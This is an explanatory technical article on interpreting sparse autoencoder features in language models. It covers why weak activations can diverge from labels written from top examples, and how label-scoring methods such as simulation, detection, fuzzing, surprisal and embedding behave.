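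The team found that examples from intervals with stronger activations fitted the interpretation better. Jermyn had examples from every interval in front of him when he wrote the interpretation, so the cause can't simply be that he worked from top examples. The team suggests that the features themselves may be slightly wrong, for instance because a learned direction is at a small angle to the ideal one.

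The authors acknowledge that the sample is small because the work is laborious. On average, Jermyn scored only about 2.5 of the 11 intervals for each unit. The study also excludes 460 of the 4,096 features, which were never active in a sample of 100 million examples or were extremely rare and had other unusual properties. With only one annotator, we can't measure how much another reader would have disagreed. Blinding helps prevent favouritism, but it may have been easy to guess which units were neurons if most of them made no sense.

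The median neuron scored zero, so Jermyn evidently didn't see patterns everywhere. The team also trained a dictionary on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the team couldn't find interpretations that made much sense for the others. This check was informal, and the paper doesn't describe it as blind.

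After inspecting many features, the authors concluded that the caveats don't affect their results, and they invited readers to check a random sample on the paper's public pages. Elsewhere in the paper, they wrote that some polysemanticity may go unnoticed in low activations.

### Ratings for four features of Claude 3 Sonnet

In the larger study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues had a language model do most of the reading. The four features they examined this way respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, monuments and popular tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure. The team chose these features because they had straightforward interpretations, which made the ratings more reliable. They said explicitly that they were not presenting the four as typical.

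Claude 3 Opus rated roughly a thousand activations for each feature, taken from the dictionary's training data, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). A score of 2 means the activating text is only loosely related to the feature, or that related text is nearby. A score of 1 means the connection is vague or lies elsewhere in the passage. The researchers checked some examples by hand to make sure Opus generally rated them correctly, but they do not report how often they agreed with it.

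Strong activations received high ratings for all four features, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. These features were chosen for their clear meanings, so the result suggests that the problem isn't confined to obscure features. It doesn't show how severe the problem is for an average feature.

The examples with weaker activations were often still related to the description. The brain sciences feature, for instance, activates on cognitive science, psychology and related philosophy as well as neuroscience. The team offers several possible reasons for the lower ratings. One is that its descriptions may be slightly wrong, and the errors show more clearly at low activations. If so, a better description could raise the ratings without any change to the feature.

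Templeton and colleagues are not too concerned about the weakest activations, which they expect to carry little meaning. They report that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve the ratings without adding much to the reconstruction error. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* treats the same weak activations as most of what the bridge feature does. Opus's ratings can't settle this disagreement because they measure how well each text fits the description, not how much the activation matters to the model.

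Templeton and colleagues also compared randomly chosen features and neurons. When people inspected 50 of each, the neurons seemed much less interpretable and typically activated in several unrelated contexts. On the same rating scale, the activations of random features were significantly more specific than those of neurons in the previous layer. These comparisons avoid the bias of picking clear features, but they show only that features do better than neurons, which is easy if the typical neuron makes no sense to a reader.

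### How much a reading can establish

Reading is most useful for finding errors. A single strongly activating sentence about an air battle is enough to show that the label "song titles" is wrong or incomplete. Reading can also reveal errors in an automatic test. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that seemed to respond to DNA sequences. Their test identified DNA by checking for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA, but at lower activations the test often did not detect any. When the team read examples where the feature and the test disagreed, all but two did involve DNA. The test had missed, for example, sequences containing a space and the characters that introduce a sequence, so this feature's weak activations fit the label better than the test had suggested.

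Confirming a label takes many more examples. Suppose that a reader draws n activating examples at random and all of them fit. The largest share of misfits, p, that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is given by

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
```

If ten randomly chosen examples all fit a label, up to 26% of the feature's activations could still not fit it, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 examples without a single misfit. Supporting the same claim separately for each of 11 activation intervals would take 649 examples for one feature. Ten top examples don't set such a limit for the rest of the range, because they aren't a random sample of it.

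Counting tokens can replace reading examples, but only for features that respond to a small set of tokens. It can't identify a feature for neuroscience, for example. Cunningham and colleagues counted which tokens activated a feature at each strength, which let them use every activation in their data. They found features that were active only on full stops, the word "the" or line breaks.

People who read the label first may also see a connection in weak examples that would never have suggested the label. Templeton and colleagues report that the transit infrastructure feature activates weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts, and they give this as an example of a weak activation that is still related to the feature's meaning. The connection is plausible, since tunnels and through-holes both let something pass through, but a reader who saw only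 the instructions would be unlikely to guess "transit infrastructure". A fairer test would show people the weak examples without the label, or ask them to pick out a text that doesn't belong, as intruder tests do.

Even a careful reading of the whole range covers only text that activates the feature, so it can show that those texts share a subject but not that the feature responds whenever that subject comes up. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) treats these as separate criteria for calling a unit monosemantic. Its other criteria are that the unit has a short description, plays a single causal role and can't be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another, as the Arabic script feature does by staying inactive on the prefix "al-".

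## Why weak and strong activations can differ in meaning

Text that activates a feature weakly usually fits the feature's label less well than text that activates it strongly. Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. both found this and suggested causes, but neither team determined which cause applies to a given feature. The autoencoder may have learned a slightly wrong direction, or the language model may store several concepts in overlapping directions. The feature may also be working correctly, with weak activations marking fainter cases of the same concept.

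### One feature, two concepts

A small invented case shows how a feature can have flawless top examples while most of its activity concerns something else. Suppose that a subject model represents concepts A and B along directions a and b, which have length one and are at right angles to each other. The two concepts never occur on the same token. They could be two languages, for instance. In a sample of text, A occurs on 100 tokens with strengths spread evenly from 2 to 10, and B on 1,000 tokens with strengths spread evenly from 4 to 8. The feature mostly follows A, but its encoder direction leans towards b:

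```
encoder direction = 0.95 a + 0.31 b        bias = −1

A at strength s:   f = 0.95 s − 1          from 0.9 to 8.5
B at strength s:   f = 0.31 s − 1          from 0.24 to 1.48
```

All 1,100 tokens activate the feature, and only 9% of them contain A. But about 92 of the 100 A tokens have activations above 1.48, and no B token does. The top 92 or so examples are therefore all A, and a reader who checked the top fifty would find no exceptions.

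Other ways of choosing examples change the mix of A and B tokens. Four examples from each decile would include three or four A tokens and 36 or 37 B tokens, so an explainer might well name B and treat A as noise. If the activation range is instead divided into ten intervals of equal width, all the B tokens fall in the lowest two and the other eight contain only A.

The encoder direction is about 18 degrees away from a. A smaller error might have no visible effect, because the bias suppresses it. B's strength never exceeds 8, so no B token activates the feature until the encoder's b component passes 0.125, a tilt of about 7 degrees. At about 14.5 degrees, all 1,000 B tokens activate it. A few more degrees of tilt can therefore turn a feature that activates only on A into one that activates mostly on B.

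### Why training can produce a tilted direction

The training loss gives one reason why an autoencoder might learn the slight angle that Bricken and colleagues suspect. Suppose that the decoder uses the same direction d as the encoder, that the sparsity penalty λ is 2, and that no other feature is active. If p is the component of the activation vector x along d, the best activation is p − 1, which matches the bias of −1 in the invented case. Activating the feature then changes the loss by

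```
‖x − f d‖² + 2f − ‖x‖²  =  f² − 2pf + 2f  =  −f²        with f = p − 1
```

Over the whole sample, a feature that points exactly along a lowers the loss by about 3,030. The tilted feature lowers it by about 3,560 because it also recovers a little of B. The weak activations on B therefore help reduce the loss as long as no other feature represents B. A separate feature for B would lower the loss by about another 26,000, and the tilt would then only add to the loss. This explanation is most plausible when the dictionary is too small to have a feature for every concept, or when too few features can be active at once.

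*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) supports the second possibility with experiments on synthetic data, where the true concepts are known. When an autoencoder was allowed too few features per token, it mixed parts of correlated concepts into one feature. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed the data better than one with the correct, separate features. These experiments support the general mechanism more than the specific case of A and B, which never occur together. Experiments on synthetic data also can't measure how often real features are mixed this way.

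Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model from a different random seed, with its own dictionary, and looked for the feature most like their Arabic script feature. The two features' activations have a correlation of 0.91, but the second feature is more specific to Arabic script at activations between 0 and 1. At least some of the first feature's weak activity on other text therefore seems to depend on the particular training run. If that activity were an unavoidable part of how such models represent Arabic, we would expect both features to show it to the same degree. Both the model and the dictionary differ, however, so we can't tell which is responsible.

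### Features that add two concepts together

When two concepts often occur together, a feature can represent their sum. Suppose the encoder points halfway between a and b, again with a bias of −1. A token with both concepts at strength 6 then activates the feature at about 7.5, and a token with only one of them activates it at about 3.2. The top examples contain both concepts, so an explainer will probably name the combination, although either concept alone is enough to activate the feature.

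A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of a feature that combines the Golden Gate Bridge with positive sentiment. A researcher may understand this feature when the bridge component is strong but not know what the feature contributes when both components are weak.

The subject model may also have merged the concepts before the autoencoder was applied. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely concepts that never occur together. Each concept determines a different next token. If the neuron is on only for the first concept, the model predicts that concept's token perfectly but otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for two of the concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7.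 The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss, even though the model isn't fitting extra concepts into a crowded space.

An autoencoder can't separate two concepts if the subject model gives them exactly the same activation vector. But the example concerns neurons in a model trained to predict tokens, whereas the autoencoder is trained to minimise squared error, which, as the team points out, doesn't always reward merging. The on-off neuron also responds equally strongly to both of its concepts, so merging alone doesn't explain why one meaning would dominate the strong activations and another the weak ones. For that to happen, the two concepts must also differ in strength or in how closely they align with the feature.

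### Interference and graded meaning

A feature can activate weakly on other text even if the encoder points exactly along the direction a, because other concepts may have directions that overlap slightly with a. Templeton and colleagues list this interference as another possible cause, and note that it could make it harder for Claude 3 Sonnet itself to activate features on precisely the right examples. If so, a better autoencoder would not remove the problem.

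Small overlaps with several concepts can add up to a weak activation. Suppose five other concepts are present on a token, each with a strength of 6 and an overlap of 0.05 with a. Each contributes 0.3, which is too little to overcome a bias of −1, but together they contribute 1.5, so the feature has an activation of 0.5 on a token unrelated to A. A different combination of concepts could do the same on the next token, so weak examples caused by this interference would have no common subject, whereas a tilt towards one concept, B, produces weak examples that are all about B.

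In *DECODE*, a system for diagnosing failures in automated labelling, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the category "noisy activation" for features whose examples show no coherent pattern. They attribute the failure to the autoencoder, not the explainer. That is reasonable for deciding whether a better label would help, but interference in the subject model could produce the same examples.

The directions for two concepts can also overlap because the concepts are related. Templeton and colleagues report that the Golden Gate Bridge feature appears to activate weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. If the model's direction for Alcatraz partly overlaps with its direction for the bridge because both are sights in the same city, an encoder perfectly aligned with the bridge direction will still respond weakly to Alcatraz. The arithmetic is the same as for interference, but here the weak activation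 carries relevant information.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that a stronger activation may represent either greater confidence that the concept is present or a more central example of it. In either case, the feature has one meaning throughout its range, so there is no interpretability illusion. The label may still be too narrow. For example, "the Golden Gate Bridge" would describe only the central examples of a concept that also includes the bridge's surroundings.

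The weak activations of Bricken and colleagues' Hebrew feature could reflect either graded meaning or interference. The feature's strong activations are highly specific to Hebrew, while its weaker ones include other languages with their own scripts. It could therefore represent something like "non-Latin script, above all Hebrew". But these languages also rarely appear in the same token, and Bricken and colleagues remark that mutually exclusive concepts are natural candidates for sharing space in a model, so the weak activations could instead be interference.

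How quickly the label's fit declines also doesn't show whether the feature has a graded meaning or its encoder overlaps with other concepts. In the invented case, the examples change abruptly from A to B at an activation of about 1.5. But if the encoder overlapped with ten other concepts to different degrees, each would become common among the examples at a different activation, and the change would look gradual, as it would if the meaning were graded.

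The idea of graded meaning also assumes that activation strength measures something consistent. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses features to find patterns in collections of text, cautions that researchers don't yet understand activation strength well. By default, its method records only whether a feature is active. But the paper reports that activation strengths are useful for writing labels, so they evidently contain some information about meaning.

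### Absorption: when another feature takes over

In feature absorption, a feature seems to follow a concept but fails to activate on arbitrary exceptions, where another feature activates instead. This description comes from Kim and colleagues' summary of earlier work by Chanin and others.

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose a specific concept always comes with a general one, as "Golden Gate Bridge" comes with "bridge", and that their directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 5. Representing them with two separate features takes a total activation of 10. A single feature that points along their sum takes only about 7.1, so the penalty is 29% lower. The feature for the specific concept then also represents the general one, so the general feature can stay at zero on those tokens.

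The Arabic script feature has gaps at the prefix "al-", where another feature activates instead. These gaps resemble absorption. Bricken and colleagues found that other features often explain such rare gaps. Some gaps are less like absorption because they follow a clear rule. When the tokeniser splits an Arabic character into several tokens, the main feature typically activates only on the last one, and a different feature activates on the first.

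When a feature doesn't activate on some tokens that fit its label, another feature may be activating on them instead, or the label may be too broad. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that their apostrophe feature doesn't activate on every apostrophe. It might represent a narrower concept, such as apostrophes in a particular context.

Absorption stops a feature from activating on some text that contains its concept. Unlike the other causes, it doesn't add unrelated text at the weak end, so reading examples from more of the activation range won't reveal it. A reader has to look for the concept in text where the feature is inactive.

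Kim and colleagues describe a broader problem, incoherent splitting, in which two features divide a concept without any meaningful boundary. For example, each might respond to an arbitrary selection of mathematical terms. Each feature looks monosemantic on its own, so one can see the problem only by comparing them.

### Features that can only be on or off

If variation in strength lets unrelated information into a feature, removing that variation should make the feature easier to interpret. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested this by training autoencoders with activations of only 0 or 1. They started from the observation that many ordinary features are interpretable only when strongly active.

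In the invented case, an ordinary feature can add a small vector on B tokens and a large one on A tokens. A binary feature must add the same vector on both, so including B carries a much larger penalty. The results at first supported this reasoning. Binary features were significantly more interpretable and more monosemantic, although reconstruction was worse.

However, the binary autoencoders also had more uninterpretable features that were active extremely often. When Quirke and colleagues adjusted the scores for how frequently features activate, the ordinary autoencoders did slightly better. The researchers suggest that polysemanticity may be impossible to remove from neural activations. Alternatively, binary autoencoders may use a smaller number of very active features to hold the information that doesn't fit. In either case, whatever caused the weak activations remains after they are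 removed.

### How much of the feature is A?

Researchers disagree about whether weak activations need an explanation at all. The invented case shows why the answer depends on how one measures a feature's activity:

| Measure | A | B | Share from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating tokens | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Summed activation | 470 | 860 | 35% |
| Summed squared activation | 2,690 | 868 | 76% |

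Counting tokens is the right way to find out what is usually present when the feature is active. By this count, the label "A" is wrong 91% of the time.

A commenter on the LessWrong post proposes dividing the sum of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations on text about the bridge by the sum of all its activations. This gives a token more weight the more strongly it activates the feature. The measure makes sense if the feature's effect on the output is proportional to its activation and equally important on every token. The first condition is close to true in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, but the second is an assumption.

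Squaring the activations weights strong ones even more heavily, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives a reason to do it. If a feature's decoder direction has length one, the sum of its squared activations over a text equals the squared size of the change in the model's activations when the feature is set to zero throughout that text. By this measure, most of what the feature adds to the model's activations comes from A. But a large change in activations doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the output, because later layers may be more sensitive to the feature on some tokens than on others.

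Strong activations can make up a minority of the total even when activations are squared. If B occurred on 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000, A's share of the summed squared activation would fall to 24%, although the top 92 examples would still all be A.

### The case for ignoring weak activations

Templeton and colleagues are not too concerned about very weak activations, arguing that the strongest ones have the most impact on the model's behaviour. The LessWrong post criticises labels based on strong activations, but its author also sees some merit in ignoring weak ones. In a reply to a comment, he suggests that for interpretability it might help to pretend that a feature becomes active only at about 50% of its maximum. Readers would then see only the concepts that are strongly present.

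In the invented case, that cut-off would be 4.25, which would remove all the B tokens but also 44 of the 100 A tokens. A cut-off of 1.5 would also remove all the B tokens and lose only eight A tokens. The best cut-off depends on where the meaning changes, and finding that point requires reading some of the weaker examples.

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) applies such a cut-off, keeping only activations above a set threshold and then dropping features with fewer than four remaining contexts. A higher threshold gives better interpretations of fewer features. At a threshold of 15, the number of interpretable features ranged from about 200 to more than 4,000, depending on the type of autoencoder. Part of that difference could come from the scale of the activations, because a fixed threshold favours autoencoders whose activations tend to be large.

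Using a threshold only to choose examples doesn't change the feature. The label then describes what the feature responds to above the threshold, so anyone who uses the label has to apply the same threshold. If the threshold is part of the autoencoder, as in JumpReLU, it sets weak activations to zero, and whatever they contributed becomes part of the reconstruction error.

That error may be small, as Templeton and colleagues observed when they set weak activations to zero. But weak activations can still track a concept even when removing them adds little error. In the invented case, the weak activations all respond to the same concept, B, but they recover only about 7% of the squared length of the B vectors, so removing them barely changes the reconstruction.

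### The case for explaining them

The commenter who proposed summed activation argues that weak activations matter because of circuits, the groups of connected features through which a model carries out a computation. A later step in a circuit can combine weak activations from several features. Several weakly active features could therefore together represent deception or a coding error, even if none of their labels mentions it. Removing a feature because of what its strong activations mean might also disrupt other computations that use its weak ones.

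The commenter mentions some evidence against this idea from Anthropic's code error feature. When Templeton and colleagues suppressed that feature on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the fault. This suggests that one feature represents much of the model's information about the error. But the team went beyond removing the feature and set it to −5 times its maximum activation, far below any value it normally takes. The experiment shows that the feature's direction strongly influences how the model handles errors, but it provides little evidence about what weak activations normally do.

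### Evidence from removing activations

The best way to settle the disagreement would be to remove weak and strong activations separately and measure the effect on the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues come closest to this test with the Arabic script feature. They set it to zero in two groups of texts, one with strong activations and one with activations about half as strong. The model became worse at predicting Arabic script in both groups, and more so where the feature had been more active. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts.

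This is good evidence that the feature has the same function at half strength as near its maximum. The evidence doesn't cover the weakest activations, where only a quarter of the tokens are Arabic script and the disagreement matters most.

The team's DNA feature shows that an activation can be useful even when the text doesn't match the label. The feature activates on the characters that introduce a DNA sequence, which are not DNA themselves. When the team removed the feature, the model became worse at predicting the sequence that followed. With a label written only from the activating tokens, this activation might look like an error.

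*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied a task in which a model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. The study ranked the features active on each input by strength and rebuilt the model's activity from the strongest ones. The top feature explained 25% of the variance, the top ten explained 84% and the top twenty explained 95%. All the active features, about 87 per input on average, explained 99.7%. By this measure, most of the weakly active features add very little to the reconstruction.

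However, variance is not a reliable guide to what the task requires. The fifteen features that the study identified as carrying information about names explained only 30.7% of the variance, even though the task is about names. The ranking also compares different features on the same input, not weak and strong activations of the same feature, so a feature could be among the strongest on a particular token while far below its own maximum.

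None of these experiments removes only a feature's weak activations. To do this in the invented case, researchers would set every activation below 1.5 to zero and check whether the model became worse at predicting what follows B. If it did, the label "A" would be missing part of the feature's function, however small that part is in the squared measure. If predictions stayed the same across many features and kinds of text, researchers would have a much stronger reason to ignore weak activations.

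## Scoring a label by predicting activations

Researchers can test a label without first deciding how much weak activations matter. They give the label to a scorer model, which sees neither the examples used to write the label nor the feature's activations, and ask it to predict where the feature will be active. They then compare its predictions with the real activations. The score depends heavily on which texts they use and how they count errors, so a label that fits only a feature's strongest activations can score nearly perfectly on one test and barely better than guessing on another.

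### Simulation

OpenAI introduced the original test, simulation, in 2023 along with its labels for GPT-2's neurons. The scorer reads the label and a text, then predicts how strongly the unit activates on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each prediction is an average of the possible values, weighted by the probability the scorer gives each one. If it gives a probability of 10% to 0, 70% to 1 and 20% to 2, the prediction is 1.1.

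The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions s and the true activations f over all the tokens in the test texts:

```
r = Σ (s − s̄)(f − f̄) / √( Σ (s − s̄)² · Σ (f − f̄)² )
```

Here s̄ and f̄ are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and a score of 0 means there is no linear relation. The predictions and activations can be on different scales, since multiplying every prediction by ten leaves r unchanged.

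According to a course page on the method, also titled *automated interpretability*, OpenAI mostly used the correlation as a substitute for ablation scoring, which takes more compute. Ablation scoring replaces the model's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the output changes. The team also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, because GPT-4 could have been writing explanations that helped a scorer predict activations but made no sense to a person.

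### Top and random fragments

Most tokens don't activate a given feature, so a small random sample of text may contain no activations to predict. The usual solution is to mix the feature's strongest texts with random ones. Cunningham and colleagues took one 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and found the 20 fragments that activated each feature most strongly. GPT-4 wrote a label from five of these. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the feature's activations on five other strong fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. The team chose the random fragments only from those in which the feature's activation varied, so each contained some activity.

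This mix mostly tests whether a label can tell large activations from zero. The invented feature that responds to two concepts shows why. It activates on 100 tokens of concept A, with an average activation of 4.7, and on 1,000 tokens of concept B, with an average of 0.86. Suppose that each of the five strong fragments contains one A token, each of the five random fragments contains one B token, and all the other tokens are at zero. The table gives the simulation score of three possible labels on this test and on the whole dataset:

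| Label | What the scorer predicts | Five top and five random fragments | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | The same activation on every A token | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| "A or B" | The same activation on every A and B token | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| "A, and more weakly B" | The average activation for each concept | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The label "A" scores 0.99 even though half of the activating tokens in the test contain B. The A tokens in the strong fragments have activations of nearly 8, so predicting zero where the true value is 0.86 hardly affects the correlation.

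More surprisingly, "A" still scores 0.79 when the test covers every token, although it is wrong about 91% of the tokens that activate the feature. If active tokens are rare, both averages in the formula are close to zero, and the correlation is approximately

```
r ≈ Σ s f / √( Σ s² · Σ f² )

label "A":        470 / √(100 × 3,558)     = 0.79
label "A or B":   1,330 / √(1,100 × 3,558) = 0.67
```

The denominator uses the squares of the true activations, and A accounts for 76% of their sum. The label "A or B" correctly identifies every activating token but scores lower than "A" because it makes the scorer predict the same strength for both concepts. Sampling the full range therefore doesn't by itself make simulation sensitive to weak activations.

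Simulation has the advantage that it can give credit for information about strength, as the third label shows. One of the five example labels from Cunningham and colleagues includes such information, describing a feature that responds to the number "5" and has moderate to low activations on personal names and some nouns. It scored highest, at 0.57, while the others ranged from −0.11 to 0.55.

Cunningham and colleagues thought the strong fragments might make the test too easy, so they repeated it with random fragments alone. The scores were much lower, but features still scored higher than the baselines, especially in the early layers. The baselines included single dimensions of the activation vector and random directions. They consider random fragments the true test if the sample is large enough, but expect a small sample to underestimate how well a label does.

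A small random sample is a noisy test. If ten random fragments each contain one token that activates the invented feature, there is a 39% chance that none of those tokens is an A token. With the label "A", the scorer would then predict zero everywhere, and the correlation would be undefined. If one of the ten were an average A token, the score would be about 0.88.

The choice of texts also affects scores given by people. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues point out in *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) that most such studies test only whether an explanation matches a neuron's top inputs. They describe this as measuring only recall, without checking weaker activations or whether other inputs that match the explanation activate the neuron. Their remedy includes importance sampling, which shows raters the most informative inputs more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling.

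### Spearman correlation and importance weights

Bricken and colleagues built a simulation test that covers the whole activation range. Claude predicted activations on a scale from 0 to 9 for 60 examples of nine tokens each, or 540 tokens per feature:

| Source of the examples | Number |
|---|---|
| The top activation interval | 6 |
| Twelve other intervals, two from each | 24 |
| Random text | 10 |
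| The feature's top tokens in other contexts | 20 |

Half of the examples therefore come from the activation intervals. The last group tests whether the label captures the context as well as the word. For a feature that activates on "the" in writing about machine learning, these examples contain "the" in other kinds of text. Claude received all 60 in shuffled order with no indication of where each came from, and the team kept them separate from the examples used to write the label.

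The team scored the predictions with the Spearman correlation, which replaces every value with its rank before calculating the Pearson correlation. Equal values share the average of their ranks. An activation of 0.86 therefore ranks above all the zeros, and only the difference in rank between it and an activation of 8 affects the score. For the invented feature, using ranks lowers the score of the label "A" on five top and five random fragments from 0.99 to about 0.71.

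Bricken and colleagues report that the distributions of Pearson and Spearman scores were almost identical. One possible reason is that examples drawn from intervals of equal width include few very weak activations. If the invented feature's range were divided into thirteen such intervals, only about six of the 30 activating examples would contain B. The label "A" would then have a Spearman score of about 0.9, if the scorer made no mistakes on the inactive examples.

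Sampling by interval gives strong activations a larger share of the test than they have in ordinary text. To correct for this, the team also calculated scores with importance weights:

```
tokens in random examples:             w = 1
tokens in examples from interval i:    w = ρ · q_i
```

Here ρ is the share of all tokens that activate the feature, and q_i is the share of those activations that fall in interval i. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and an interval contains 2% of its activations, each token in that interval's examples has a weight of 0.000002. The weights determine how much each token counts in the Spearman correlation.

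The team acknowledges that the correction creates a new problem, because inactive tokens far outnumber active ones. For a feature active on one token in 10,000, the ten random examples contribute 90 tokens with a total weight of 90. The other 450 tokens have a combined weight of at most 0.045, so over 99.9% of the score depends on text where the feature is almost never active. The examples with top tokens in other contexts have the same weight as the top interval, so these difficult cases also barely affect the score.

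A label can then score well if the scorer almost always predicts zero. This favours labels that are too restrictive, while even a few false alarms greatly lower the score. Many features had importance-weighted scores close to zero, and the team used unweighted scores for its main results.

Part of the correction is still useful. A tester can weight each interval by q_i when calculating label recall, and report errors on inactive text separately. The weighting lowers the recall of the label "A" from about 80% over ten intervals to 9%.

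### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should work as a classifier that separates activating text from inactive text. They reason that because a feature is usually zero, knowing when it is active and guessing its average strength there would capture most of its variance. This isn't true of every feature. For the invented feature, the label "A or B" identifies every activation but captures only 45% of the variance, the square of its correlation of 0.67. It is still useful to know whether a label identifies the activating text, and testing this takes much less compute than predicting a strength for every token.

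In detection, the scorer reads the label and five shuffled passages, and outputs 1 or 0 for each to predict whether the feature activates on it. Activating passages test the label's recall, and inactive ones test its specificity. The scorer doesn't have to find the token that activates the feature, so a label can score well even if it describes the right kind of passage but the wrong words in it.

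In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether every marked token fits the label. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the label is about positions in American football, so marking "tight end" is correct and marking "about" and "men" is not. Fuzzing tests whether a label identifies the right tokens, but a label can score highly by naming the right words without specifying the contexts in which they activate the feature.

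For example, the label for one feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal or descriptive tone. The label scored 0.9 in fuzzing, where the scorer recognised marked words such as "is" in "this is needed". It scored 0.43 in detection because so many ordinary sentences fit that description.

Another feature in the same layer scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation. Its label begins "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters". In fuzzing, the marked text was either part of a link, which the scorer accepted, or outside any link, which it rejected. In simulation, the scorer also had to predict which parts of a link activate the feature, and the label doesn't specify them. The fuzzing score would probably have been lower if some of the incorrect marks had been on inactive parts of links.

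For the invented feature, detection shows the failure of the label "A" clearly, provided that the sample covers the activation range by quantile. Suppose that the test uses passages with one activating token each. With 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 inactive passages, the results would be:

| | Passages | Correct with label "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Activating, containing A | about 9 | about 9 |
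| Activating, containing B | about 91 | 0 |
| Inactive | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | about 109 (55%) |

Guessing would score 50%. If the tester used the 50 strongest passages and 50 random passages where the feature was inactive, the same label would be right every time. The 55% score doesn't show whether a better label exists, since a feature that responds to unrelated things at every strength could produce the same result. Scoring each activation decile separately would show that the label works in the top decile and almost nowhere else.

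### Surprisal and embedding

Two other scores use a number for each passage instead of the scorer's yes-or-no answers. Each score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage receives a higher number than a randomly chosen inactive one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Surprisal scoring uses the fact that a description of a text can make the text easier to predict. A base model, meaning one trained only to continue text, assigns a probability to the passage x after reading the label and again after reading a vague description:

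```
v(x) = log p(x | label) − log p(x | "Various unrelated sentences.")
```

If the label fits, v should be higher for activating passages. This test would probably work better for labels about subjects than for labels about grammar, because a label about the Antichrist makes many words in a passage more likely, while a label about conjunctions does little to predict a passage's other words. Paulo and colleagues think their set-up for this score could be improved.

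Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. A model with 400 million parameters turns the label and every passage into vectors, and each passage is scored by the cosine similarity between its vector and the label's. A model with 7 billion parameters gave similar scores. Because the method compares whole passages, it can miss features that depend on individual words. A label about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 in simulation, where the scorer correctly picked out "plus", but 0.43 in embedding, because the sentences were not about conjunctions.

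The reverse happened with a label describing words that connect clauses or indicate direction, movement or progression. It scored 0.74 in embedding, since most of the activating passages mentioned motion, but only 0.04 in simulation. In one passage, the scorer predicted activity on "waited" and missed the phrase "to close down", where the feature was active.

Paulo and colleagues also propose intervention scoring, which concerns a feature's effect on the output instead of the text that activates it.

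### Costs and agreement with people

The costs below are for scoring 100,000 features with 100 examples each, at the prices Paulo and colleagues used. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between each score and human ratings.

| Score | Llama 3.1 70B as scorer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scorer | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 | 0.69 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 | 0.60 |
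| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 | not separately reported |
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | not given | not given | 0.34 |
| Embedding | about $50, with an embedding model | – | 0.32 |

Simulation can process a whole text at once only if the tester can see the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its prompt. Companies that sell access to the leading closed models don't provide these, so a tester without a local model would have to predict one token at a time, which would cost about 30 times as much as fuzzing or detection.

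Simulation also benefits more from a strong scorer than fuzzing or detection does. When Claude replaced Llama 70B, the median simulation score rose from 0.29 to 0.33, while the median fuzzing score stayed at 0.76 and the detection score fell from 0.74 to 0.72. Replacing Llama 70B with Llama 8B lowered the simulation score to 0.26 and the fuzzing and detection scores to 0.70. A label's score therefore depends partly on the scorer's ability, so scores from different scorers aren't directly comparable.

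Human raters judged 81 labels against 700 passages in total, with at least five passages per label. Their four options ranged from a label unrelated to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens. With only 81 labels, a correlation of 0.69 is compatible with a true value between roughly 0.55 and 0.79, so fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection is uncertain. The top rating also refers to tokens, which may favour fuzzing over methods that judge whole passages.

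A label that is too broad could also receive top ratings. The rating options suggest that the passages all came from activating text, in which case raters would never see the inactive text that the label also describes. Agreement with the ratings would then mainly show that a score reflects label recall.

Paulo and colleagues also compared the five scores on 800 labels, using Llama 70B for simulation, fuzzing and detection. These are the Spearman correlations:

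| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing and simulation scores agree because both depend on the active tokens. Embedding and surprisal scores agree because both depend on the whole passage, and detection is closer to them than to simulation. Two scores can disagree without either being wrong, since a label can describe the right passages but the wrong tokens, and a single score would not show this. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using fuzzing and detection together, and keeping embedding for quick comparisons or finding clearly bad labels.

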